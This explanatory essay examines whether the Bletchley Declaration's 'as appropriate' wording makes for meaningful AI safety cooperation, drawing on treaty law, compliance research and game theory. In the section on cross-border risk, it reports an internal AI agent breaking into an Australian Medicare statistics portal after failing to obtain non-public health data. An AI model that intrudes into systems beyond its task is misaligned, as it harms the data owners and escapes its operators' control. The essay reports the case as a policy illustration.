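# Do international AI safety agreements that let each country act "as appropriate" amount to meaningful global collaboration?

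## What did countries agree at Bletchley Park in 2023, and why is it disputed?

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they resolved to work together to understand the danger and, "as appropriate", to act on it. This wording, a discretion clause, lets each government judge whether it has to act. Since the week of the summit, people have argued about whether an agreement on such terms is cooperation or only an announcement of it.

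### The summit and its aims

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the summit, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea to 2018. A House of Lords committee had heard how far British investment in AI lagged behind American and Chinese investment, and it suggested that Britain could act as a convener instead, starting with a London summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The summit took place four years later than that, after ChatGPT had appeared and the emphasis had moved from ethics to safety. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release timed to Sunak's meeting with President Biden at the White House, the UK government raised the prospect that participants would "agree safety measures" for the most significant risks.

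The summit focused on frontier AI. The UK government's official introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 therefore stops meeting it as better ones arrive. Officials were mainly concerned about misuse, for example by someone who wants help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system stops following its developers' intentions.

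On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for Bletchley: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of what AI could do for the public good. The second objective bears most on whether Bletchley was real cooperation. It called for "a forward process" for countries to keep working together on frontier AI safety, including how best to support national and international regulatory frameworks. Such a process covers who meets next, about what, and with what evidence, but it is not itself a rule. The objective left open how to divide the work between national law and international rules. The government also promised "a roadmap for longer-term action", but none of the five objectives mentioned a treaty.

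About 150 people attended, including ministers, company heads, academics and representatives of civil society. Besides the rich democracies of the G7, the countries included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024.

### Why the risk crosses borders

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officially published by the UK government, the signatories said they met because many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". A company can train a model in one country and offer it over the internet almost everywhere else. If it publishes the model's files for download, no government can recall the downloaded copies.

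A low-stakes Australian case from 2026 shows how this works. In June, staff at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set an internal AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) to research public spending on medicine by searching the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. In the Prime Minister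 of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) of 24 September, Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal details. He called the delay, and the way OpenAI had given notice, unacceptable.

Apart from the portal's own security, everything that might have prevented the breach was in another country: the agent's safeguards, the decision to give it access to the open internet, and the monitoring of what it did there. Australia investigated, complained and planned new legislation, but testing an unreleased American model is primarily a matter for the company and the United States.

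### What the summit produced

Three documents came out of the two days, and people often run them together.

Countries first agreed on the Declaration, which named the risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier AI. The signatories' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries. The UK government (2023) called the Declaration "a world-first agreement" that day.

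A smaller group issued a statement on government safety testing on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries as its backers (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), together with the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models developed on their territory, before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where a model "will be deployed". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quotes Sunak as saying that companies had been left to "mark their own homework" until then.

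This was more concrete than the Declaration, but it was non-binding, as Axios noted, and limited in scope. Australia and the United States both backed it, but a government could have followed it fully without warning the Australian government about the agent in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was using that model internally and had not deployed it in Australia.

China did not back the testing statement. A week after the summit, Cuéllar (2023) wrongly wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed the commitment on testing before release. None of the four is on the official list. The government's report to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), may have added to the confusion by crediting the testing plan to "an unprecedented range of attendees" without naming the countries.

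Reports also conflicted on whether China took part in the second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues first reported for Reuters that its representatives had not joined that day's talks. A day later, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported the Chinese science ministry's statement that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph. The ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal.

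The third document, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), is the host's account of the discussion, with some British priorities mixed in. It contains the summit's strongest proposals. Several participants suggested that governments would eventually have to give the companies' voluntary commitments a legal basis. Another proposal was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before release once the model reached a given level of ability. A third was that governments test models early in training. The participants adopted none of these proposals but agreed to return to them at later summits.

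The summit also led to new institutions. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The countries present also supported a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Sunak (2023) said, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France a full one a year later.

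In a statement that BusinessLIVE (2023) quoted on the first day, the British government counted the Declaration itself as fulfilling the objective of a forward process. This is fair in a narrow sense, since there was a next meeting, a shared body of evidence was on the way, and a group of governments meant to keep testing on the agenda. The same ten countries and the EU took up testing again in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The promised roadmap is harder to find, because the chair's summary lists topics for further discussion but sets no deadline for deciding them.

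### Declarations, treaties and soft law

Much of the dispute over Bletchley is about what sort of agreement it was. International law starts from sovereignty, a state's right to make and enforce the law on its own territory without outside direction. A foreign government therefore cannot simply order a company in the United States or China to test its models there.

However, states can also make binding agreements, which create legal duties. These are usually treaties, which the Department of Justice Canada defines as legally binding written agreements between states under international law. A treaty may also be called a "convention" or "protocol". States usually ratify a treaty, meaning that they formally accept it, often after a vote in parliament.

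The Canadian department describes a declaration as a generally non-binding statement of principles that may carry political or moral force, and adds that states do not sign and ratify declarations. Ministers who said 28 countries had "signed" at Bletchley were using the word loosely. The United Nations Treaty Collection points out that some declarations do create obligations, so whether one is binding depends on what the states intended, not just on its title. There was little doubt in this case, and the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported straight after the summit that the Declaration did not legally bind anyone to act.

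Such texts are soft law, meaning declarations, codes and commitments that states or companies make without a legal duty to keep them. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental agreements, classifies declarations this way. Still, a government that ignores its own declaration may lose some standing with other governments, and a soft-law text sometimes leads to a binding one.

### The dispute

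Early critics focused on what the governments had left out. The University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), dated 3 November, collects reactions from the university's academics. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher, thought it was too early to judge the summit, but said it would have succeeded if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement and failed if it left only some nice photographs and "a toothless and vague declaration". She did not count agreeing that AI is risky as progress, because everyone already knew that. Keegan McBride, who studies AI and government, thought the Declaration "unlikely to amount to much" and pointed out that the G7's work on AI and a new American executive order had undercut the summit. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said the signatories had agreed to continue meeting and discussing, and asked why they were so reluctant to take any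 step towards hard regulation.

These complaints rest on the idea that a promise commits someone only if it is possible to break it. If each government decides for itself whether action is appropriate, it keeps its promise whether it does a great deal or nothing.

Defenders replied that the critics were comparing Bletchley with an unattainable agreement. Ciaran Martin wrote in the same University of Oxford collection that the alternative was "nothing at all", not a better event. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, a Fortune column from the first day, conceded that there were few firm commitments but called the Declaration a promising start. He thought this was to be expected of the first text of its kind, a compromise between outright rivals with different legal systems. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the headlines focused on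 the feat of getting China, the EU and the United States to sign together when they seemed to agree on very little else. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the Declaration a "statement of intent" and said that China's participation had produced a common language for discussing shared interests. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement", but part of his case was the mistaken belief that China had accepted the testing plan.

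The testing statement does not prove that nothing stronger could have been signed. It drew ten countries, without China, a day after a more general text drew 28, but the host had chosen who attended the second day's session. The British government described that session as a small group of "like-minded" representatives, and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. It is not publicly known whether China rejected the statement or never had a real chance to accept it.

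Securing China's signature was not the only reason for leaving countries discretion. The ten countries and the EU were mostly close partners, yet they still planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and to work with other governments "as appropriate". Ana Valdivia, another of the Oxford academics, noted that Sunak considered it premature to legislate on AI even in Britain. The host government was therefore unlikely to press others for a treaty. South Korea's science minister did call on the first day for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, but a policymaker familiar with the various AI talks told CSIS that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon. The defenders' claim is therefore plausible, but Bletchley did not test it.

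The two camps disagreed less than their language suggests. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought that bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, but also that the Declaration's value might be "largely symbolic". Véliz acknowledged that symbolism is sometimes enough to make a difference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, found the breadth of the consensus heartening and said that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), written on the first day, he hoped that governments would use the Korean summit to work out which standards must be international and which they could leave to national discretion, a distinction the Declaration does not make.

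## What does the Bletchley Declaration oblige a country to do?

The Bletchley Declaration does not legally oblige a country to do anything, and it obliges a country to do very little even as a political promise, because almost nothing a government did or failed to do would clearly break it. Both conclusions depend on the declaration's wording, so this section covers the text before the law.

### What "as appropriate" applies to

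The official text on the UK government's website contains "as appropriate" three times, "where appropriate" twice, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice. These seven hedges start in the fifth paragraph, where the signatories move from describing the benefits and dangers of AI to discussing what governments might do.

The most important hedge concerns whether to act at all. The signatories resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". On the natural reading, "as appropriate" applies only to "act", so they resolved to study the risks regardless, but to act on them only if somebody judges that appropriate.

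Two other hedges make cooperation itself optional. The signatories planned to build national safety policies, "collaborating as appropriate", and they noted the relevance of cooperation, "where appropriate", on common principles and codes of conduct. A government that sees no need for a common code does not have to discuss one. The Declaration also says that international collaboration should try to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate". This hedge is harmless enough, since nobody expects every country to take part in every project.

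Under the Bletchley Declaration, governments "could" classify AI risks, "where appropriate", based on their national circumstances and legal frameworks. These hedges allow two countries to put the same model in different risk classes, or one of them to have no classes at all. The declaration mentions national circumstances again in the agenda near the end, where the signatories planned to focus on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety" and recognised that their approaches might differ. This hedge is weaker because it assumes that each country will have a policy and allows only for differences between them.

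That agenda item is the closest the Declaration comes to a minimum duty for every party, whatever its circumstances. The word "building" is not qualified, so a signatory with no policy on frontier AI would struggle to justify that. But the item sets no deadline and describes a policy only through a few examples, such as tools for safety testing and expertise in the public sector, so a short strategy paper would probably be enough.

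One could read "as appropriate" more generously, to mean that action becomes appropriate once the danger is serious enough, whatever a government thinks. The context supports this reading, because the signatories had just accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and had called it especially urgent to understand the risks and how to address them. A critic can use this reading against a government that does nothing. However, the signatories did not agree on how serious the danger must be, and they gave no outsider the authority to decide that a country had reached that point.

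### The verbs

Treaty drafters usually mark a duty with "shall". The Declaration does not contain that word, or "undertake" or "agree". The signatories affirmed five times, reaffirmed once, welcomed three times, recognised twice, noted twice and encouraged once. Most of these verbs only record what governments think. The exception is "encourage", which the governments used to urge others to act. They wanted "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, in a "context-appropriate" way, so developers have discretion too.

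The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "must" only once, to say that safety must be part of every stage of an AI system's life, and it does not say whose job this is. Its strongest language about responsibility concerns the developers of frontier AI, who were not parties to it. The phrase "countries should" also appears only once, in saying that they should "consider the importance" of regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". This wording warns against regulating too heavily at least as much as it calls for regulation.

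This leaves "resolve", which the signatories used four times and which is the only verb that commits them to future conduct of their own.

### Could anyone show that a country had broken it?

The critics complained that nobody could break such a promise. As a test of that claim, the table lists what conduct, if any, would show a breach of each of the four "resolve" sentences.

| What the signatories resolved to do | Conduct that would show a breach | How clear the breach would be |
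|---|---|---|
| Work together inclusively, through existing international bodies, towards safe and responsible AI | Leaving every international body that deals with AI | Hardly at all: there is no named body, and joining one discussion is enough |
| Intensify, sustain and broaden cooperation on frontier AI risks, and "as appropriate act" | Cutting joint work below its level in November 2023. Failing to act is not a breach | Partly: there is a starting point, but no measure of cooperation |
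| Support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety | Refusing all support, or obstructing the network | Hardly at all: any kind or amount of support will do |
| Sustain a global dialogue and continue research on frontier AI safety | Boycotting all the talks and ending all such research | Fairly, but only in this extreme case |

The wording also makes it hard to tell what any one country must do. The subject of each sentence is "we", and "we" resolved to intensify "our cooperation", which depends on all the signatories. If cooperation declines, every government can blame the others. The promise to "continue" research is also unclear, since a country that had no research on frontier AI safety in 2023 has nothing to continue.

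A signatory that tested no models, passed no laws and required nothing of its AI companies would still keep all four resolutions if it sent a delegation to every summit and nominated a scientist for the research network. A signatory that spent heavily on testing and required developers to fix what the testers found would keep them too. The agenda item on national policies might embarrass the first government a little, but nobody could show that it had broken a commitment.

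The only date in the Declaration is in the sentence "We look forward to meeting again in 2024". That sentence is about as specific as anything in the text, but it does not oblige a country to attend the meeting.

### When a text is binding

A vague promise can still be legally binding, so the wording of the resolutions does not by itself settle whether they are legally binding. That depends on what the states intended, under rules found mainly in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Sometimes the parties state their intention. Otherwise, it has to be inferred from the context, the negotiating history, the form of the agreement and the nature of its commitments (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, *The Concept of Legalization*, 2000).

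The signatories at Bletchley did not label their declaration non-binding. Other governments have been more careful. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* quotes a description of that American-led text as "a series of non-legally binding guidelines". Abbott and colleagues wrote that, in practice, people assume significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

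On that view, a text's silence about whether it is binding could be awkward, but more recent work gives that silence less weight. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions on how to tell treaties from non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, introduced the first five in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. An agreement is binding only if the participants had a common intention to be bound, and if they did not state their intention, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence together. Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the discussion also brought out that a missing disclaimer does not by itself make a text binding.

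Courts have had to make this judgement several times, and Forteau (2025) collected their decisions for the Commission in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*. In the 1978 Aegean Sea case, Greece relied on a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers to bring a dispute before the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the document's form did not decide the matter. It looked above all at the terms and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn them up, and found no unconditional commitment to go to court.

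The same approach led to the opposite result in Qatar v. Bahrain in 1994. The document was only the minutes of a meeting, but it listed commitments instead of just summarising the discussion, so the Court ruled that it created rights and obligations. The Court also held that the document's terms would prevail even if Qatar were shown not to have intended to conclude such an agreement. A state therefore cannot escape a clear promise by saying later that it never meant to be bound.

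The nearest comparison to Bletchley is a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea that China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in 2002. An arbitral tribunal examined its verbs in a case between the Philippines and China. The governments mostly "reaffirmed" existing obligations, "agreed to work" towards a future code of conduct, and stood ready to continue their consultations. They also used "undertake", which treaties often use to create a duty, to promise self-restraint and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The document was formal and signed, and its participants called themselves "Parties". Even so, after also examining the negotiations, the tribunal concluded that the governments had not intended it to be legally binding on how they settle disputes.

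The Bletchley Declaration has fewer of these treaty-like features than the South China Sea declaration. It ends with a list of "the countries represented", without signatures, and has no provision for ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. The International Court of Justice considered such features in the maritime boundary case between Somalia and Kenya, where it treated a memorandum of understanding as a treaty partly because it had a clause on entry into force and the ministers who signed it were "duly authorized" to do so. The UK government, which chaired the Bletchley summit, described the Declaration as an agreement "recognising a shared consensus", which is not how governments normally describe new legal duties. Judging by its text and circumstances, the Declaration is clearly not legally binding.

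Non-binding agreements can still matter in law. Santalova mentions that they can help interpret an existing treaty, contribute to customary law (rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law), or serve as a step toward a new treaty. But these effects depend on what governments do later, and none of them makes acting "as appropriate" a duty.

### Clauses that let a state judge its own case

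If the same governments had put "as appropriate" into a treaty, the phrase would still give them a lot of discretion, but perhaps not complete freedom.

Lawyers call a clause self-judging when it lets a state decide whether the clause applies to it. Such clauses usually contain wording like "if it considers" or "if it decides". Most arms control agreements have one. Abbott and colleagues quote the clause that lets a party withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. By contrast, the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict certain rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", but a state that does so may have to convince the European Court of Human Rights that the restriction was necessary.

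"As appropriate" falls between the two because it doesn't say who judges what is appropriate. If a treaty with a court used the phrase, the judges could ask whether action was appropriate. The Bletchley Declaration has no court, so each government decides for itself by default.

Courts have kept some control even where a treaty expressly makes the state the judge. In Djibouti v. France (2008), the International Court of Justice considered a treaty on help with criminal investigations. It let either country refuse a request if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. France had refused to hand over a case file. The Court accepted that France had very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. The Court did not find bad faith, but it did find that France had broken another article of the treaty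 by failing to give Djibouti reasons for the refusal.

In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel reasoned similarly in Russia – Traffic in Transit. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. Russia relied on an exception in trade law for action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel disagreed and examined for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations. It also held that a state must identify its security interests in good faith, and that its measures must at least plausibly protect them. Russia met this standard and won the case.

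A government with this kind of discretion must therefore have a genuine reason, and may have to state it. The Bletchley signatories do not face even this modest requirement. In both cases the duty of good faith came from a binding treaty, and the parties had accepted a body that could hear the complaint. Santalova reports that members of the International Law Commission were cautious about extending the principle to non-binding agreements. Abbott and colleagues thought it might have some effect there, mainly by weakening a state's objections to later developments. For instance, a Bletchley signatory might find it harder to argue that frontier AI is a purely domestic matter.

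### Obligation, precision and delegation

When people call an agreement weak, they may mean several different things. Abbott and colleagues distinguish three properties, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others:

- Obligation is how far the rules legally bind the parties.
- Precision is how clearly the rules define what the parties must do.
- Delegation is how far the parties have given others, such as a court or an international organisation, the authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

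The Bletchley Declaration ranks low on a scale of obligation that runs from unconditional duties down to texts whose parties expressly deny any intention to be bound. It belongs just above the bottom, with recommendations and guidelines, because it contains no such denial.

Its precision is also low. Most of the "resolve" sentences belong on the lowest step of that scale, which is for rules where no one can determine whether a party has complied. The sentence on dialogue and research is slightly higher, because people would at least recognise a complete boycott.

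The Declaration delegates almost no authority. The lowest level on the delegation scale is a forum for negotiations, which is a fair description of a series of summits. The scientists who write the report on the state of AI safety science can inform governments, but they have no authority to interpret the Declaration or to rule that a country has fallen short of it.

The Declaration scores low on all three, which puts it in the last row of the paper's classification, along with the Group of 7. In this classification, more legalised agreements are not better in themselves, and the scores do not measure how ambitious an agreement is or how much it changes. A vague rule can even have more effect than a precise one. In the paper's example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly", but not for a speed limit of 55.

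The classification is most useful here because it separates whether an agreement is binding from how much discretion it leaves. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is binding and gives countries no discretion over an embassy's archives, which are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". The articles of the International Monetary Fund are also binding, but on some economic policies members only have to "endeavor", with due regard to their circumstances. The 1992 climate convention and the Council of Europe's convention on AI contain similar hedges. By contrast, Agenda 21, a 1992 plan for sustainable development, is detailed but was never meant to be legally binding.

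The two properties often go together in practice. Abbott and colleagues cite the US State Department's manual, according to which very general undertakings with no criteria for performance frequently reflect an intention not to be bound. "As appropriate" therefore reduces what the signatories promised and is also evidence that they did not mean the promise to be legally binding.

Vague wording does less damage when an independent institution has the power to interpret it. For example, the founding treaty of the European Economic Community banned agreements between companies that distorted competition, without listing every such agreement, and European courts and officials developed the ban into a detailed body of law. Most international agreements have no such institutions, so the states that are supposed to follow a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. The Bletchley Declaration also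 leaves interpretation to the states that agreed to it, which makes its vagueness more damaging.

The Declaration is both non-binding and vague, and governments could fix either weakness without fixing the other. If they ratified the current text as a treaty, a country that did nothing about frontier AI might owe the others an honest explanation, but it would probably not be in breach. Governments could instead keep the Declaration non-binding and replace "as appropriate" with a promise to test every frontier model developed on their territory before its release and publish the date of each test. No court could enforce that promise, but anyone could check the dates, and a government that had tested nothing could no longer claim to have kept its promise.

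## When does leaving the decision to each country count as cooperation?

Leaving the decision to each country can count as cooperation if the agreement leads governments to do things they otherwise would not. Joint research may convince a government that a safety rule is worth adopting even if others don't, or regular talks may convince it that the others will adopt the rule too. But where each government does better by leaving the work to others, an "as appropriate" clause lets them all do so.

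### Three tests

Diplomats often call an agreement meaningful when rivals have signed it, and lawyers when it legally binds them. A third test is whether anyone handles frontier AI more safely as a result. It helps to keep these tests separate, because passing either of the first two doesn't show that an agreement passes the third.

An agreement passes the change test if it leads countries to do something they would not have done without it. Compliance alone is not enough. Chayes and Chayes (1993) mention in *On Compliance* that members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their catch quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

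The breach test is whether an outsider could show that a country had broken the agreement. Under the Bletchley Declaration, an outsider could do this only in extreme cases. A precise promise can pass the test even if it isn't legally binding.

An agreement passes the coverage test if it includes the countries whose conduct decides the outcome. The number of signatories is a poor guide to this. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, so a treaty among a hundred other countries would reach very little frontier development. The countries that matter can also change. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. A country with no AI industry today could become important just because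 its rules are lighter.

The change test matters most, and the other two mainly indicate whether a change is likely to last once it becomes a burden. The change test is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the agreement. In a review of research on treaty violations, Simmons notes that governments write treaties for specific purposes, so it is hard to tell how much of their later conduct results from the treaty and how much from the purpose behind it.

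### What a good record of compliance shows

By the early 1990s many scholars had concluded that governments usually keep their international agreements, even with little threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this but suspected that most agreements require very little.

A low number of treaty breaches means little unless one knows how demanding the rules were, because governments choose what they sign and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem with school concerts. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds equally few mistakes in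 both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They proposed estimating depth by comparing the treaty's requirements with the situation when states signed it, or with the trend in the years before. On either measure, much Cold War arms control was shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at its existing level, and let the Soviet Union finish the launchers it was building. The next treaty, SALT II, reduced launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

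An AI agreement could be just as shallow. Suppose a government has already decided to open an AI safety institute when it signs a promise to build up its testing expertise. If it then opens the institute as planned, it has fully kept its promise, even though the agreement didn't change what it did.

Downs and colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishments, using a model of two trading countries. Each country starts with a tariff of 100 percent on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more, for a while, if it cheats and the other does not. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. These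 figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as an interest rate of 5 percent, but deeper cuts need stronger punishments whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit.

Chayes and Chayes, whose work was one of the main targets of this argument, thought that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the rule is unclear, the government lacks the money, staff or expertise to carry it out, or the promised changes take longer than expected. Their examples include the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half of the member states had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Sanctions would not have enabled them to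 do so. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and expected more from clearer rules, practical help and discussion.

They also defended loose first agreements, which can lead to more serious work even when critics dismiss them as the lowest common denominator. Governments may settle for a general rule when they doubt that they or others can meet a strict one. The ozone treaties began in 1985 with a convention that only required countries to cooperate on research and policy "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities", wording close to that of the Bletchley Declaration. Within two years governments had negotiated a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out.

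Neither side could prove its case from compliance records. Chayes and Chayes said they assumed a general tendency to comply because the assumption was useful. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument "fizzles" if countries are seldom tempted to cheat on real agreements.

Both sides cite the history of oil pollution at sea. Between 1954 and 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and tankers far exceeded the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all tankers complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes's approach regard the case as a model of it. Downs and colleagues replied that a port could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because the new rule made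 violations easy to see and detention made them expensive.

For agreements like Bletchley, the dispute over whether most breaches come from unclear rules or from temptation matters less than it first appears, because the parties need an agreement that passes the breach test in both cases. Unclear rules have to be made clearer, and other countries can respond to a breach caused by temptation only after establishing that it took place.

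### Three countries and a safety rule

A small example shows when discretion does damage. Suppose each of three countries can adopt a safety rule for its AI developers. A country that adopts the rule loses 5 units but prevents 3 units of harm to every country, including itself. The table shows the net result for each country.

| Countries that adopt the rule | Result for each adopter | Result for each non-adopter |
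|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 |
| Two | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| All three | 9 − 5 = 4 | – |

Whatever the others do, a country that adopts the rule loses 5 and gains 3 from its own decision, so it is 2 better off without the rule. No country therefore adopts it, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 4 it would have had if all had adopted it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's "pursuit of self-interest" leads to a poor result for the group (Barrett, 1999).

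Nobody in this example acts in bad faith, and a promise to adopt the rule "as appropriate" would change nothing, because each country could honestly conclude that adoption was not appropriate for it. A firmer promise would not help either if countries could drop it without consequences. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines a similar problem with emissions and describes such promises as "cheap talk" that leaves the original game unchanged.

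A penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise would solve the problem. Repeating the decision might also solve it, without any court. Suppose the countries decide every year whether to keep the rule, and the others drop it as soon as one of them does. A country that cheats gets 6 instead of 4 in the first year, then 0 instead of 4 in every later year, so cheating leaves it worse off unless its government cares very little about the future. But this works only if the others can see that a country has dropped the rule and agree that this was a breach. A discretion clause makes it harder to agree, because the country can claim that the clause allowed what it did.

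The example also shows why coverage is a separate problem. If two of the countries made a deal without the third, each would get 1, which is better than nothing. The third would get 6 by staying out, more than the 4 it would get by joining. The two could threaten to abandon their deal unless it joined, but if they did, they would lose the little they had gained. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, therefore argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

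The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, summarises Barrett's account in *Why Cooperate?*: once enough countries had joined, those that stayed out faced trade sanctions, so free-riding became expensive and members could expect others to follow. By contrast, Downs and colleagues called the same treaty shallow because most of the cuts came before countries ratified it. The two views are compatible if the threat of sanctions mattered mainly for latecomers, but they show how much an estimate of the treaty's depth depends on which countries one examines.

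A strict agreement would be easier to reach if only willing countries joined. Downs and colleagues suggested that this may be why many deep agreements have few members and large ones tend to be shallow, but they said they did not know whether countries have to choose between a deep agreement and a large one.

### When research or trust is enough

The result changes if shared research shows that a country's own safety rule spares it harm worth 6 instead of 3, perhaps because a dangerous model does most of its damage at home. The country then adopts the rule even without a duty to, since 6 is more than 5. If all three countries learn this about their own rules, and each still gains 3 from each of the others' rules, they all adopt the rule and end up with 6 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 7 each.

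In this version, an agreement to do joint research passes the change test, although it contains no promise to adopt anything. This is the best theoretical argument for the scientific side of the Bletchley process. Blomquist and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, a "privileged group", which is an economist's term for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They also warn that great powers acting alone may set off a race that cancels some of the benefit.

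However, the research has to change the decision. If it only raises the country's estimate of its own benefit from 3 to 4, the government still does nothing. Reassuring findings could also lead a country that had been about to act to hold back.

In another version, the rule averts harm only if all three countries adopt it, for example because a single reckless developer anywhere could cause the disaster. Each country then gains 9 if all three act and nothing otherwise. A country that expects the other two to act will act as well, because doing so leaves it 9 − 5 = 4 better off. If it expects either of them to hold back, it will hold back too, because acting would lose it 5 and gain it nothing. It is therefore stable for all three to act or for none to, and the outcome depends on what the countries expect of each other. A country should act if it thinks the chance that both of the others will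 act is greater than five in nine, or about 56 percent.

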